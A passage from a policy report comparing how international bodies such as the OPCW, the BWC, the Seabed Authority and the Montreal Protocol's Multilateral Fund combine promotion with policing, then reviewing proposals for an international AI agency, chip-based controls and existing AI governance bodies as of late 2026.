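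Much of this training also helps the inspectors. Some courses prepare laboratories for the tests they must pass before they can analyse samples for the OPCW, and former trainees often go on to help their governments carry out the convention. The OPCW's research grant rules (2026) favour proposals that support verification. The IAEA's work on cancer and wheat has no such connection with its inspections. But the OPCW's grant rules also favour research on toxic chemicals, which could help a weapons programme as well as the people trying to detect one. The OPCW follows its trainees' careers, partly through alumni networks, but its published evaluations mostly record how useful participants found the courses and don't show whether anyone misused the training.

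The main dispute is over export controls. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, a group of supplier countries began to coordinate their controls on the ingredients and equipment for making such weapons. This Australia Group works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it continued after the convention took effect. Iran, Cuba and others have argued that a country that accepts OPCW inspections should not face restrictions from a group it doesn't belong to. They cite a clause in Article XI that forbids members to keep trade restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". The suppliers reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so the convention itself requires them to be careful about what they sell. Both sides have a point, since the clause doesn't specify which restrictions are incompatible.

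The cooperation programme has done little to settle this. The OPCW's 2025 progress report describes courses over many pages, but its section on the exchange of chemicals and equipment has only two short paragraphs, about consultations and sharing information. A separate scheme for passing on used laboratory equipment depends on donations, and the report mentions a search for donors but no transfers. Countries that wanted easier trade have therefore mostly received training. India, which had long criticised the Australia Group, dealt with the problem differently by joining it in 2018.

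Not all developing countries want more aid and less inspection. The OPCW approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India's statement, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), urged the organisation to make sure it carried out all 241, the usual number before the Covid-19 pandemic. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supported 241. China, the second-largest contributor, still had concerns about the number and particularly emphasised help for developing countries in its statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*.

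A shortage of money can hurt both jobs. GAO found that budget problems in 2001 left the OPCW able to complete only 200 of 293 planned inspections, and that it also cut its cooperation work. When the OPCW adopted its budget for 2026 and 2027, 32 members were behind on their contributions, and it acknowledged that late payments were harming its work.

Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2013, and investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members suspended its right to vote and hold office. Syrian representatives still attended a workshop on the cooperation programme in November 2024, when the government responsible for the attacks was in power. As at the IAEA, the members could punish a breach but made little use of aid cuts to do so. The aid was probably too small to matter to a government fighting for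 survival.

The OPCW has as many members as the United Nations despite its small aid programme, so countries may not need generous help to accept inspectors. But the Chemical Weapons Convention had other advantages in attracting members. It bans chemical weapons for every member, while the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and many armed forces had already lost interest in chemical weapons.

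### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A small support unit at the UN in Geneva organises its meetings and collects information that members volunteer. The Soviet Union took advantage of the lack of inspectors to run a large secret weapons programme, which the outside world learned about mainly from defectors.

Article X of the convention promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. No organisation is responsible for carrying this out. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each member can therefore decide for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance. One government might count a vaccine donation or a university scholarship as compliance, while another might say that neither makes up for an export licence it was refused.

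The risk of spillover is high. A laboratory that grows a dangerous virus to make a vaccine has the virus and knows how to grow more of it, and both the sample and the skill are hard to take back. Much other help, such as training doctors to recognise an outbreak, carries less risk and would also be useful after a biological attack.

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an organisation with both jobs, receiving declarations and sending experts to visit laboratories while also promoting peaceful cooperation. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats but could expose commercial secrets and American research on defence against biological attack. It also feared that the cooperation provisions would weaken export controls. The organisation's promotional role therefore contributed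 to the protocol's failure, though the American objections to the inspections might have been enough to block it on their own.

Members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including cooperation and verification. They also proposed two new bodies, called mechanisms, one to organise peaceful cooperation and one to review scientific developments. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report (CBW Events, 2025). Another in February 2026 made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

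The most recent session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, describes it in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Delegates mark agreed passages of the draft report in green and those accepted only informally in yellow. By the end of the session, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, but every agreement is provisional until members accept the whole document, and any member can block it.

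Cooperation caused several of the remaining arguments:

- Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves.
- India recalled that the cooperation fund was originally going to rely on compulsory contributions, and that negotiators had switched to voluntary ones to win agreement.
- The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from the European Union, which is not a member of the convention. The United States objected to donors that aren't members.
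- Delegates disagreed about how much say donors should have in the small group that would oversee the cooperation work.

These disputes affect verification because the working group has to adopt everything together. A dispute over a refused shipment of laboratory equipment could block a text on inspections that nobody had objected to. Negotiators rearranged paragraphs so that the decisions on the two new bodies would mirror each other. Guthrie takes this as a sign that governments see the two as politically connected.

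The two subjects are also connected in a more practical way, because exporters and importers would each like the other to move first. Exporters have more reason to refuse a sale when no inspectors can tell them what a foreign laboratory is doing. Importers have less reason to accept inspectors if they expect refusals to continue afterwards, as happened under the chemical convention.

Still, cooperation wasn't the only obstacle. In August negotiators agreed on almost all of the topics for future talks on verification, while the cooperation fund remained in dispute. The United States also questioned whether any verification arrangement should be legally binding, an issue unrelated to who pays for training. Guthrie reports that Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the talks. Verification is also harder in biology than in nuclear work, because a small laboratory can grow a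 dangerous organism from a tiny sample, so inspectors can't look for a missing quantity of material as they can with plutonium.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Success would create the two new bodies and another working group to discuss verification, but no inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that failure could make the process implode. Some delegates now wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks an obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That treaty makes no promise of cooperation, so nobody would have to balance one new body against the other, but the countries that want cooperation would get nothing for agreeing.

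### The International Seabed Authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind, and it created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. Article 153 requires the Authority to organise and control mining, Article 145 to protect the marine environment, and Article 140 to share the economic benefits fairly. The danger is mostly environmental, because machines collecting metal-rich lumps from the sea floor would destroy habitat and stir up clouds of sediment.

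Developing countries have a claim on the minerals as well as on the proceeds. A company from a rich country that wants to explore for these lumps may have to offer the Authority two areas of equal estimated value. The Authority reserves one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority may one day run.

There are no mining profits to share yet, because the Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining. Its budget of roughly $11 million a year comes from its members and from charges on the companies that explore. Even a successful industry might not produce much for each country. If a mine sold $1 billion worth of metal a year and paid a 5 per cent royalty, that would raise $50 million, or about $290,000 for each of the Authority's 170 members if divided equally.

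Critics say the Authority has a conflict of interest because it regulates an industry that it is also supposed to launch and that would pay it royalties. They made much the same complaint about the American agency that leased the seabed to oil companies and policed their drilling. The voting rules add to the suspicion because a country needs many more allies to block a mine than to get it approved once the Authority's expert commission has recommended the application. The 36-member Council must then approve it unless two-thirds of those voting object, including a majority in each of the Council's voting groups.

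Individual officials have also faced this charge. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the Authority's staff had given a Canadian firm, now called The Metals Company, data that helped it obtain valuable areas reserved for developing countries. The firm works in these areas through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority denied wrongdoing. In 2023 a German minister accused its Secretary-General, Michael Lodge, of taking sides in members' debates over how quickly to allow mining. Lodge denied this too. In 2024 members replaced him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had promised more openness.

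Defenders of the Authority reply that the law requires it to do both jobs and that it has not rushed to allow mining. It has closed nearly 2 million square kilometres of the Pacific's main mining zone to protect wildlife. Its contracts also require companies to study the deep sea before disturbing it, and much of what scientists know about these places comes from that work. But low metal prices and difficult engineering have also held the industry back, so the absence of mining is weaker evidence of the Authority's caution than it seems.

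The Authority has rules for exploration but hasn't finished its mining code, the rules for commercial extraction. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to complete them. The Council missed that deadline in July 2023 and its own target of July 2025, and was still negotiating at the end of that year. By then about 40 governments wanted a ban or a pause on mining. The remaining arguments concern environmental limits, inspection and the size of the payments, so disagreements over each of the three jobs in the Authority's mandate are delaying the others.

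The United States has never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and within days The Metals Company applied for one covering an area it had explored under a contract from the Authority. The Council could cancel that contract, but the company would keep what it had learned about the sea floor. A body that controls access to a resource loses much of its leverage when a powerful outsider offers the same access on easier terms.

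### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts the production and use of gases that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of these gases. China and India, which expected to sell many refrigerators, would not join without help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to provide that help, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests that assistance can win consent, although countries that stayed outside the protocol also faced a ban on trade in the restricted gases.

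Under Article 10 of the protocol, richer members pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the harmful gas. If a factory's new production line would cost $3 million using CFCs and $4 million using a substitute, the Fund can pay the $1 million difference. Seven developing and seven developed countries govern the Fund, and decisions need a majority in both groups. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects.

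In this arrangement, the benefit itself brings a country into compliance. A country that accepts a new refrigerator line gets a modern factory and stops using CFCs at the same time, whereas a research reactor could also be used to make plutonium. The Fund also generally requires factories to destroy the old equipment, which makes it expensive to return to CFCs.

The earlier model of a state's decision to stay can show how much this matters. In its second case, the state received 12 units of aid, donors could revoke 40 per cent of it, and spillover (k) was 0.3. The pull of the aid was 12 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 1.2, less than the remaining temptation of 5, so the state left. If, with the same amount of aid and the same inspection, each unit of aid instead reduced the value of cheating by 0.1 units, k would be −0.1. The pull would then be 12 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 6, and the state would stay.

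The Fund approved roughly $4 billion for projects in its first three decades, and members agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The Fund deserves only part of the credit, because rich countries cut their own use without its money and chemical companies developed affordable substitutes. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to cut them too.

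The Fund releases money for large programmes in instalments, usually after an independent check that the country has met its targets, and it can reduce the next payment if the country has used too much. It can therefore withdraw most of the benefit until the factories are finished. When countries miss their targets, the protocol's compliance committee normally asks for a plan and offers more help before it considers punishment. This works well when a government lacks money or trained staff, but less well when its factories are deliberately cheating.

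In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. A year later researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, but this had not prevented illegal production. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The Fund had not detected the problem, and the reports that governments file had not revealed it. Scientists could detect it because CFC-11 from a hidden factory eventually reaches air that anyone can sample, whereas uranium hidden in a tunnel leaves no such trace.

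Paying for restraint can also encourage the wrong behaviour. A separate UN carbon-trading scheme rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas produced when making a common refrigerant. The payments were so much higher than the cost of destroying the gas that some factories apparently made extra refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy.

### Comparing the four

| Arrangement | What members get | Risk of misuse | Who pays | Who inspects | Do benefits stop after a breach? |
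|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Training, laboratory skills, small research grants | Fairly low | All members, plus donors | OPCW inspectors | Members can suspend rights, but Syria mainly lost its vote |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A promise of equipment, materials and knowledge | High for some work | Individual governments, perhaps a voluntary fund | Nobody | No set procedure |
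| Seabed Authority | Access to minerals, data, training, a share of any proceeds | Environmental damage | Members and exploration companies | The Authority and sponsoring countries | The Council can suspend or cancel contracts |
| Multilateral Fund | Money and equipment for substitutes | Low | Richer countries | Governments report, independent experts check, scientists test the air | Later payments can shrink or stop |

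Governments have quarrelled over export controls under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. The IAEA has large programmes for both promotion and policing, the OPCW's aid programme is much smaller than its inspectorate, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency for either job. But all three treaties promise "the fullest possible exchange" of something that suppliers consider dangerous. The quarrel therefore probably comes from the promise, in which case moving promotion into a separate organisation would not end it. The three cases are not independent, however, because many of the same governments take the same sides in each.

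It is harder to say which arrangement works best. The ozone treaty has the best results, but its members had the easiest problem, because no army wanted CFCs and companies could sell a substitute. A fund like the treaty's could work for another technology only if donors could pay for a safe substitute that recipients wanted about as much as the dangerous version. The OPCW has succeeded with a small aid programme, but this may likewise be due more to the declining appeal of chemical weapons than to the organisation's design.

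Comparing existing bodies also leaves out the ones that governments refused to create. The organisation proposed in the 2001 draft protocol on biological weapons would have had both jobs, and it might have become a useful inspectorate or a weak one that cleared states that were breaking the ban.

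## Who has proposed a dual mandate for AI, and what exists so far?

Most public discussion of an international body for AI has been about copying the IAEA. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning attempts to build AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

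### Which proposals include promotion?

Comparisons with the IAEA can mislead, because it has both an inspectorate and an aid programme, and some people who cite it want only the inspectorate. OpenAI's founders proposed a similar inspectorate for AI, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release them. They expected AI to make the world much richer, but they didn't ask the agency to spread the gains.

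Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide for an international AI institution, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), which rejects the comparison. Such calls from company heads are hard to interpret because they may reflect real fear of the technology, a preference for one set of international rules over dozens of national ones, or both.

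Some proposals deliberately leave out promotion. Bayer (2025) argues for an EU-led organisation concerned only with preventing AI catastrophes, hoping that countries will agree more easily on a narrow task. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* likewise warns the UN against creating a broad agency without a specific mandate. But according to a Lawfare article, proposals for an "IAEA for AI" generally include distributing AI's benefits worldwide as well as setting and monitoring safety standards.

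The first calls contained little detail, and critics such as Afina and Lewis soon objected that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the model to work. Researchers produced the more detailed designs, most of which include some form of AI benefit sharing, meaning efforts to widen international access to the economic and social gains of AI.

### Separate institutions for separate jobs

Law and Ho asked whether the IAEA's dual mandate could be a model for AI. Their two-page article cites Roehrlich's favourable history of the agency, but also the more worrying studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow. Other works have described what an AI agency might do.

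Lewis Ho was also the lead author of one of these, written with colleagues from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work among four institutions:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance
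- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or build AI systems and distribute them
- an AI Safety Project, which would do research on making AI safer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Promotion would mainly be the Collaborative's job. Private companies may charge more than poor countries can afford, or build systems that work badly in those countries' languages. The Collaborative could negotiate lower prices, adapt the systems and pay for training and infrastructure. It is modeled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries, and on the IAEA's fuel bank.

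The Governance Organization would do the policing. Its oversight might range from reading countries' reports on themselves to inspecting the large data centres where companies train AI. Ho and colleagues think a small group of leading AI countries might have to deal with urgent risks first, though wider membership would help in the long run.

The two bodies could still support each other. Countries might get the Collaborative's technology only if they joined the Governance Organization's regime. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries that the Governance Organization had not certified. A country that broke the rules could therefore lose access to the Collaborative's technology and some of its export markets for AI.

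This keeps the nuclear bargain while giving each job its own staff and leaders, which is the better arrangement under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. But the inspectors would have to persuade another organisation to withdraw a benefit, and its managers might resist if governments judged them by how many countries they served. Ho and colleagues do not claim that their division of the work is the best, and they allow that one institution could take on several of the roles. However, the combinations they mention all involve safety research, and none combines promotion with inspection.

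### Belfield's agency and the chip agreement

Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the most literal copy of the IAEA, an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and share the benefits. He borrows the wording of its dual mandate from the IAEA's Statute but significantly widens the scope. Article II of the Statute covers only the IAEA's own assistance, whereas Belfield's agency would be responsible from the start for how anyone in its member states develops or uses frontier AI.

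The agency would focus on the few companies that can afford to train such systems. It would first check that they had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Later it might monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that show how much computing a company has done without revealing what it was for. Inspectors would visit data centres last. To protect trade secrets, they might examine only randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

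Belfield says much less about promotion, though he suggests training, computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public benefit. The five stages of his plan lead from testing AI models to auditing data centres, and none is mainly about sharing benefits. Governments that followed the plan in order would have an inspectorate long before they had an aid programme, whereas the IAEA developed its aid programme first.

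A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its leverage, as the NPT does for the IAEA. Only countries that complied with the agency's standards could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A country that broke the rules would lose this access and could regain it by complying again.

Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Reports from six firms, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register of chip owners. The controls would affect less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and a tiny share of all chips.

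Advanced chips also go out of date, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them. Suppose suppliers cut off a country that has 100,000 of the latest chips, and new chips double in performance every two years. After four years, the country's chips would do only as much work as 25,000 new ones. The country would fall behind, but its computers would keep running, unlike a power reactor, which stops without fresh fuel. Cutting off chips is therefore a slow punishment, and it might come too late to stop a country that already had enough chips to do something dangerous.

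As a possible remedy, Belfield describes chips that need regular electronic permission to keep working. If the permission stopped, the chip would slow down or switch off, so suppliers could withdraw a benefit after delivering it. Engineers would first have to make the mechanism secure, and governments would have to accept computers that foreigners could disable.

He expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China, because of the rivalry between the US and China, Chinese anger at export controls and fear of espionage. Leaving China out would make agreement easier, but one of the leading AI powers would go uninspected. The Soviet Union, by contrast, belonged to the IAEA from the beginning. He accepts that critics might call the chip agreement unfair in the same way as the NPT, and that the plan would make much less sense if companies could reach the frontier without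 vast numbers of chips.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain in which benefit sharing has a larger role. Members would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting these two commitments. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace.

The countries that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for others, especially members in the Global South, whereas payments to the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary. Recipients could choose subsidised use of AI systems, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help write the terms from the start, because some of them feel that programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short, and because China may offer help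 with fewer conditions.

The rules would cover only systems that could contribute to a large-scale catastrophe. A central organisation would issue standards, and each government would apply them to its own companies. The organisation's experts might carry out inspections, and members might review one another. The most powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. A country that failed to comply could be expelled and cut off from frontier AI hardware and software.

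O'Keefe recognises that expulsion would mean little if the country could keep what it had received, such as computers and model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI system work. Some benefits on his list are much easier to withdraw than others, since a donor can end subsidised access overnight but cannot retrieve every copy of a set of weights.

*Chips for Peace* covers both promotion and policing in one agreement but does not clearly assign both to one organisation. Member states have the duty to share, as they do under Article IV of the NPT, and O'Keefe does not say who would run the programmes. The central organisation might only set standards and inspect, in which case its inspectors would have no aid programme to protect. But O'Keefe worries that governments will go easy on their own leading AI companies for the sake of national security.

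The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit non-democracies. He thinks that if China built its own advanced chip industry, it would seriously weaken the agreement unless it were a member.

### Starting with the United States and China

*Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025), RegulatingAI's summary of a podcast interview, describes Mark Robinson's plan, which would include both the United States and China from the start. The two countries would first make an agreement, possibly by 2028, on the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. If that built enough trust, it could grow into a UN-backed agency with a director general, a board of governors and about 70 staff, whereas the IAEA has several times that many inspectors alone. Robinson previously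 led the team that negotiated agreements for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and arranged about $7 billion of contributions from its seven members, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mark Robinson*.

The agency would balance the interests of the leading AI powers, middle-ranking countries and the Global South, as Robinson believes the IAEA did for countries with and without nuclear technology. RegulatingAI's *The Global Code* (2025) gives each group a stake in shaping the rules. It offers influence over the technology more than equipment, money or training, so it is the least specific of these plans about what members would receive. Neither summary describes a penalty for breaking the rules.

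Robinson cites ITER, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, as proof that rivals can share valuable knowledge. But ITER is a weak precedent for policing, because its members joined to build something together and did not have to open their laboratories to inspectors. Belfield says it has far fewer military implications than frontier AI. It also took 20 years to negotiate, according to Robinson.

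### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rival design that relies on trade instead of aid. Its International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions that regulate AI well enough and leave national regulators to inspect companies. The closest models are the UN bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. Belfield contrasts this design with his own agency, which would inspect companies and data centres itself, though he sees the difference as one of degree.

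Member countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from places without a certificate, and they might also deny those places advanced chips. If a country sold other members $2 billion worth of such goods a year, losing its certificate could cost it up to that amount in annual sales. A country that exports no such goods would lose nothing under the import ban. The trade incentive is therefore strongest for countries with an AI industry to regulate and weakest for those most likely to want assistance.

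| Design | What it promotes | What it polices | Who joins | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Cheaper and better-adapted AI, training, infrastructure | Safety standards, perhaps data centres | Leading AI countries first if risks are urgent, ideally many more | Possible loss of access and export sales |
| Belfield | Training, computing infrastructure, public projects | Frontier AI companies and their data centres | Probably US allies, without China | No large imports of advanced chips until it complies |
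| O'Keefe | A choice of access, computing capacity, training or cash | Each country's regulation of high-risk AI | US and democratic allies, then most willing states | Expulsion and loss of AI hardware and software |
| Robinson | A say in the rules | At first, AI in nuclear command | US and China, then a UN-backed agency | Not specified |
| Trager and colleagues | Mainly trade between certified countries | Whether each country regulates AI adequately | Countries that want a certificate | Loss of the certificate and of export sales |

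The penalties in these designs are mostly commercial. The IAEA could withhold a training course or some prospecting equipment from a country that broke the rules, while the proposed AI bodies would rely on their members to withhold chips, AI systems or customers. This could be a much stronger threat, but a few governments and companies would control it. The designs are also not fully independent of each other, since Ho and Trager each worked on the other's proposal, and Belfield and O'Keefe both build on the same American export controls.

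### What exists in late 2026

No global body yet has a dual mandate for AI or the right to inspect the data centres where companies train it. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that governments would create several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency, and so far they have.

The main AI body the UN has created is a scientific panel of 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines. All 193 member states set it up, and it has issued its first assessment of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI will affect everyone's future. Its governance can't belong to a few*. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* dates this preliminary report to July 2026. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues suggested. It can inform governments about the evidence on AI's benefits and dangers, but it doesn't distribute AI or check what anyone is doing with it.

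The UN also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss rules and exchange experience. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) urged the Dialogue to adopt a roadmap for both policing AI and promoting it. One part would create a common way to test frontier AI, and another would link governance to fair access. Governments would negotiate the details in annexes. In principle, they could then settle one subject before the other, which they have not managed to do in the talks on biological weapons.

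The UN may set up a separate fund to promote AI, which would have no inspectors. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to fund AI training and other capacity-building in developing countries, taking account of an earlier proposal for a global fund. Such a fund's income could be as uncertain as that of the IAEA's aid programme.

A series of summits outside the UN has shifted its focus from AI's dangers towards its benefits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, in 2023. Meetings in Seoul and France followed, and in February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit, the first in the Global South, as the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) recounts. The summits have addressed both dangers and benefits, but they produce declarations and voluntary promises. At least until 2024, they had no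 permanent staff, since each host provided its own.

The closest thing to a shared inspectorate is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form it at the Seoul summit in 2024. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which fits their joint work of comparing testing methods and running exercises. An institute can learn a good deal about a dangerous system if the company gives it access, but the network cannot demand access or punish a country. Belfield nevertheless hoped that his proposed agency would grow out of the network, because methods that the institutes agree on could become international standards.

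China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Chinese leaders emphasised cooperation on innovation and help for developing countries, along with coordination of rules, so the proposal is mostly promotional. The organization might also give countries another source of help. That competition, which O'Keefe expected, would weaken any American-led scheme that relied on withholding access.

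In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which could become the first step in Robinson's plan. Such talks can reduce misunderstandings and help prepare an agreement. But they don't give anyone the right to inspect data centres, and other countries neither take part nor receive any benefits.

One regional body, the European AI Office, has both jobs. It enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and is also supposed to support AI research and innovation in Europe. But its promotional work is meant to strengthen Europe's own industry, so the office resembles the old US Atomic Energy Commission more than the IAEA. It can also rely on EU law and courts, which no global agency could do. Its enforcement record will be the first real evidence of whether a body that promotes AI is too lenient when it inspects it.

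Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that international AI governance is at risk of failure and may need a crisis to progress rapidly. But in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued in July that governments should use that month's UN meetings in Geneva to start building a global agency. The nuclear record gives some support to Chatham House's view, since the IAEA's members accepted stricter inspection only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

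Norway and Finland's plan comes closest to a dual mandate of any that governments have proposed. But Norway's aim of keeping gaps in access from widening is weaker than the IAEA's duty to spread the benefits of atomic energy.

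## Can the benefits of AI be shared without spreading its dangerous capabilities?

A hospital can treat cancer with radiation without owning a uranium enrichment plant, so the IAEA can support the treatment while refusing to help with enrichment. AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers. A model that helps a nurse write up her notes may also be able to help somebody break into the hospital's computers. An AI agency with a dual mandate would therefore have to consider how it gives help as well as what the help is for, because it would have much more control over a model that users log in to than over one they can download and copy.

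### Objections to the nuclear comparison

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Afina and Lewis argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because it is mostly software and companies design it for use throughout society. Software is also easy to copy, and copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create the kind of shortfall that an inspector may notice when someone steals uranium.

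*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds several other common objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, it changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Countries also disagree about the danger. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the bombing of Japan had made the nuclear threat obvious before governments created the IAEA. Experts still argue about whether, when and how AI might threaten global security.

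The disagreement about danger may matter less than it seems. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich draws on her research into the IAEA to reject the simple story that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved in the early decisions thought they couldn't stop the spread. Private ownership doesn't invalidate the comparison either, since a government can license an AI company much as it licenses a company that runs a reactor.

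The more serious problems are that AI has many uses, which makes it hard to decide which help to refuse, and that it can be copied freely, which makes a refusal hard to enforce. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### How much chips can control

Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments focus on this hardware because software is hard to control. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, inspectors can count them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The paper compares chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. Belfield and O'Keefe are among the co-authors, so it isn't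 independent support for their own plans for chip agreements.

The hardware is concentrated in a few places, so an inspectorate would have a manageable number of sites to visit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15 per cent. But chips are harder than uranium to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. According to the US Department of Justice, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

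Efficiency is a bigger problem than smuggling. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released a downloadable model and claimed that it rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of training a new frontier model has not fallen in the same way, but a person who wants to misuse AI may only need to run a model that somebody else has trained.

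Better chips and methods also reduce the hardware needed to train a model with a given ability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to train today, and the number halves every year. After seven years it would take about 80 chips, which inspectors could easily miss. Sastry and colleagues accept that this will happen, but think chip controls can influence when a capability spreads more than whether it does. They think society should use the extra time to build defences.

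If a company publishes a model's weights, it removes even that delay. Sastry and colleagues note that a bomb's design is often not enough to build one, because the maker still needs the material. But a model's weights already contain the result of the expensive training, so a person with moderate expertise can skip that step. The researchers see no obvious nuclear parallel.

It is hard to say how long downloadable models will take to gain a capability that closed models already have. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, described the best downloadable models as relatively close to the best closed ones. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced cyber capabilities were unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long. OpenAI sells tools for defending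 against cyberattacks, so it has an interest in making the matter sound urgent. Neither source estimates the gap in months, which an agency would need for planning, but both suggest that withholding a capability would only delay its spread.

### Seven forms of sharing

The GovAI report divides benefit sharing into three approaches: sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits. Each approach covers several kinds of help, which carry different risks.

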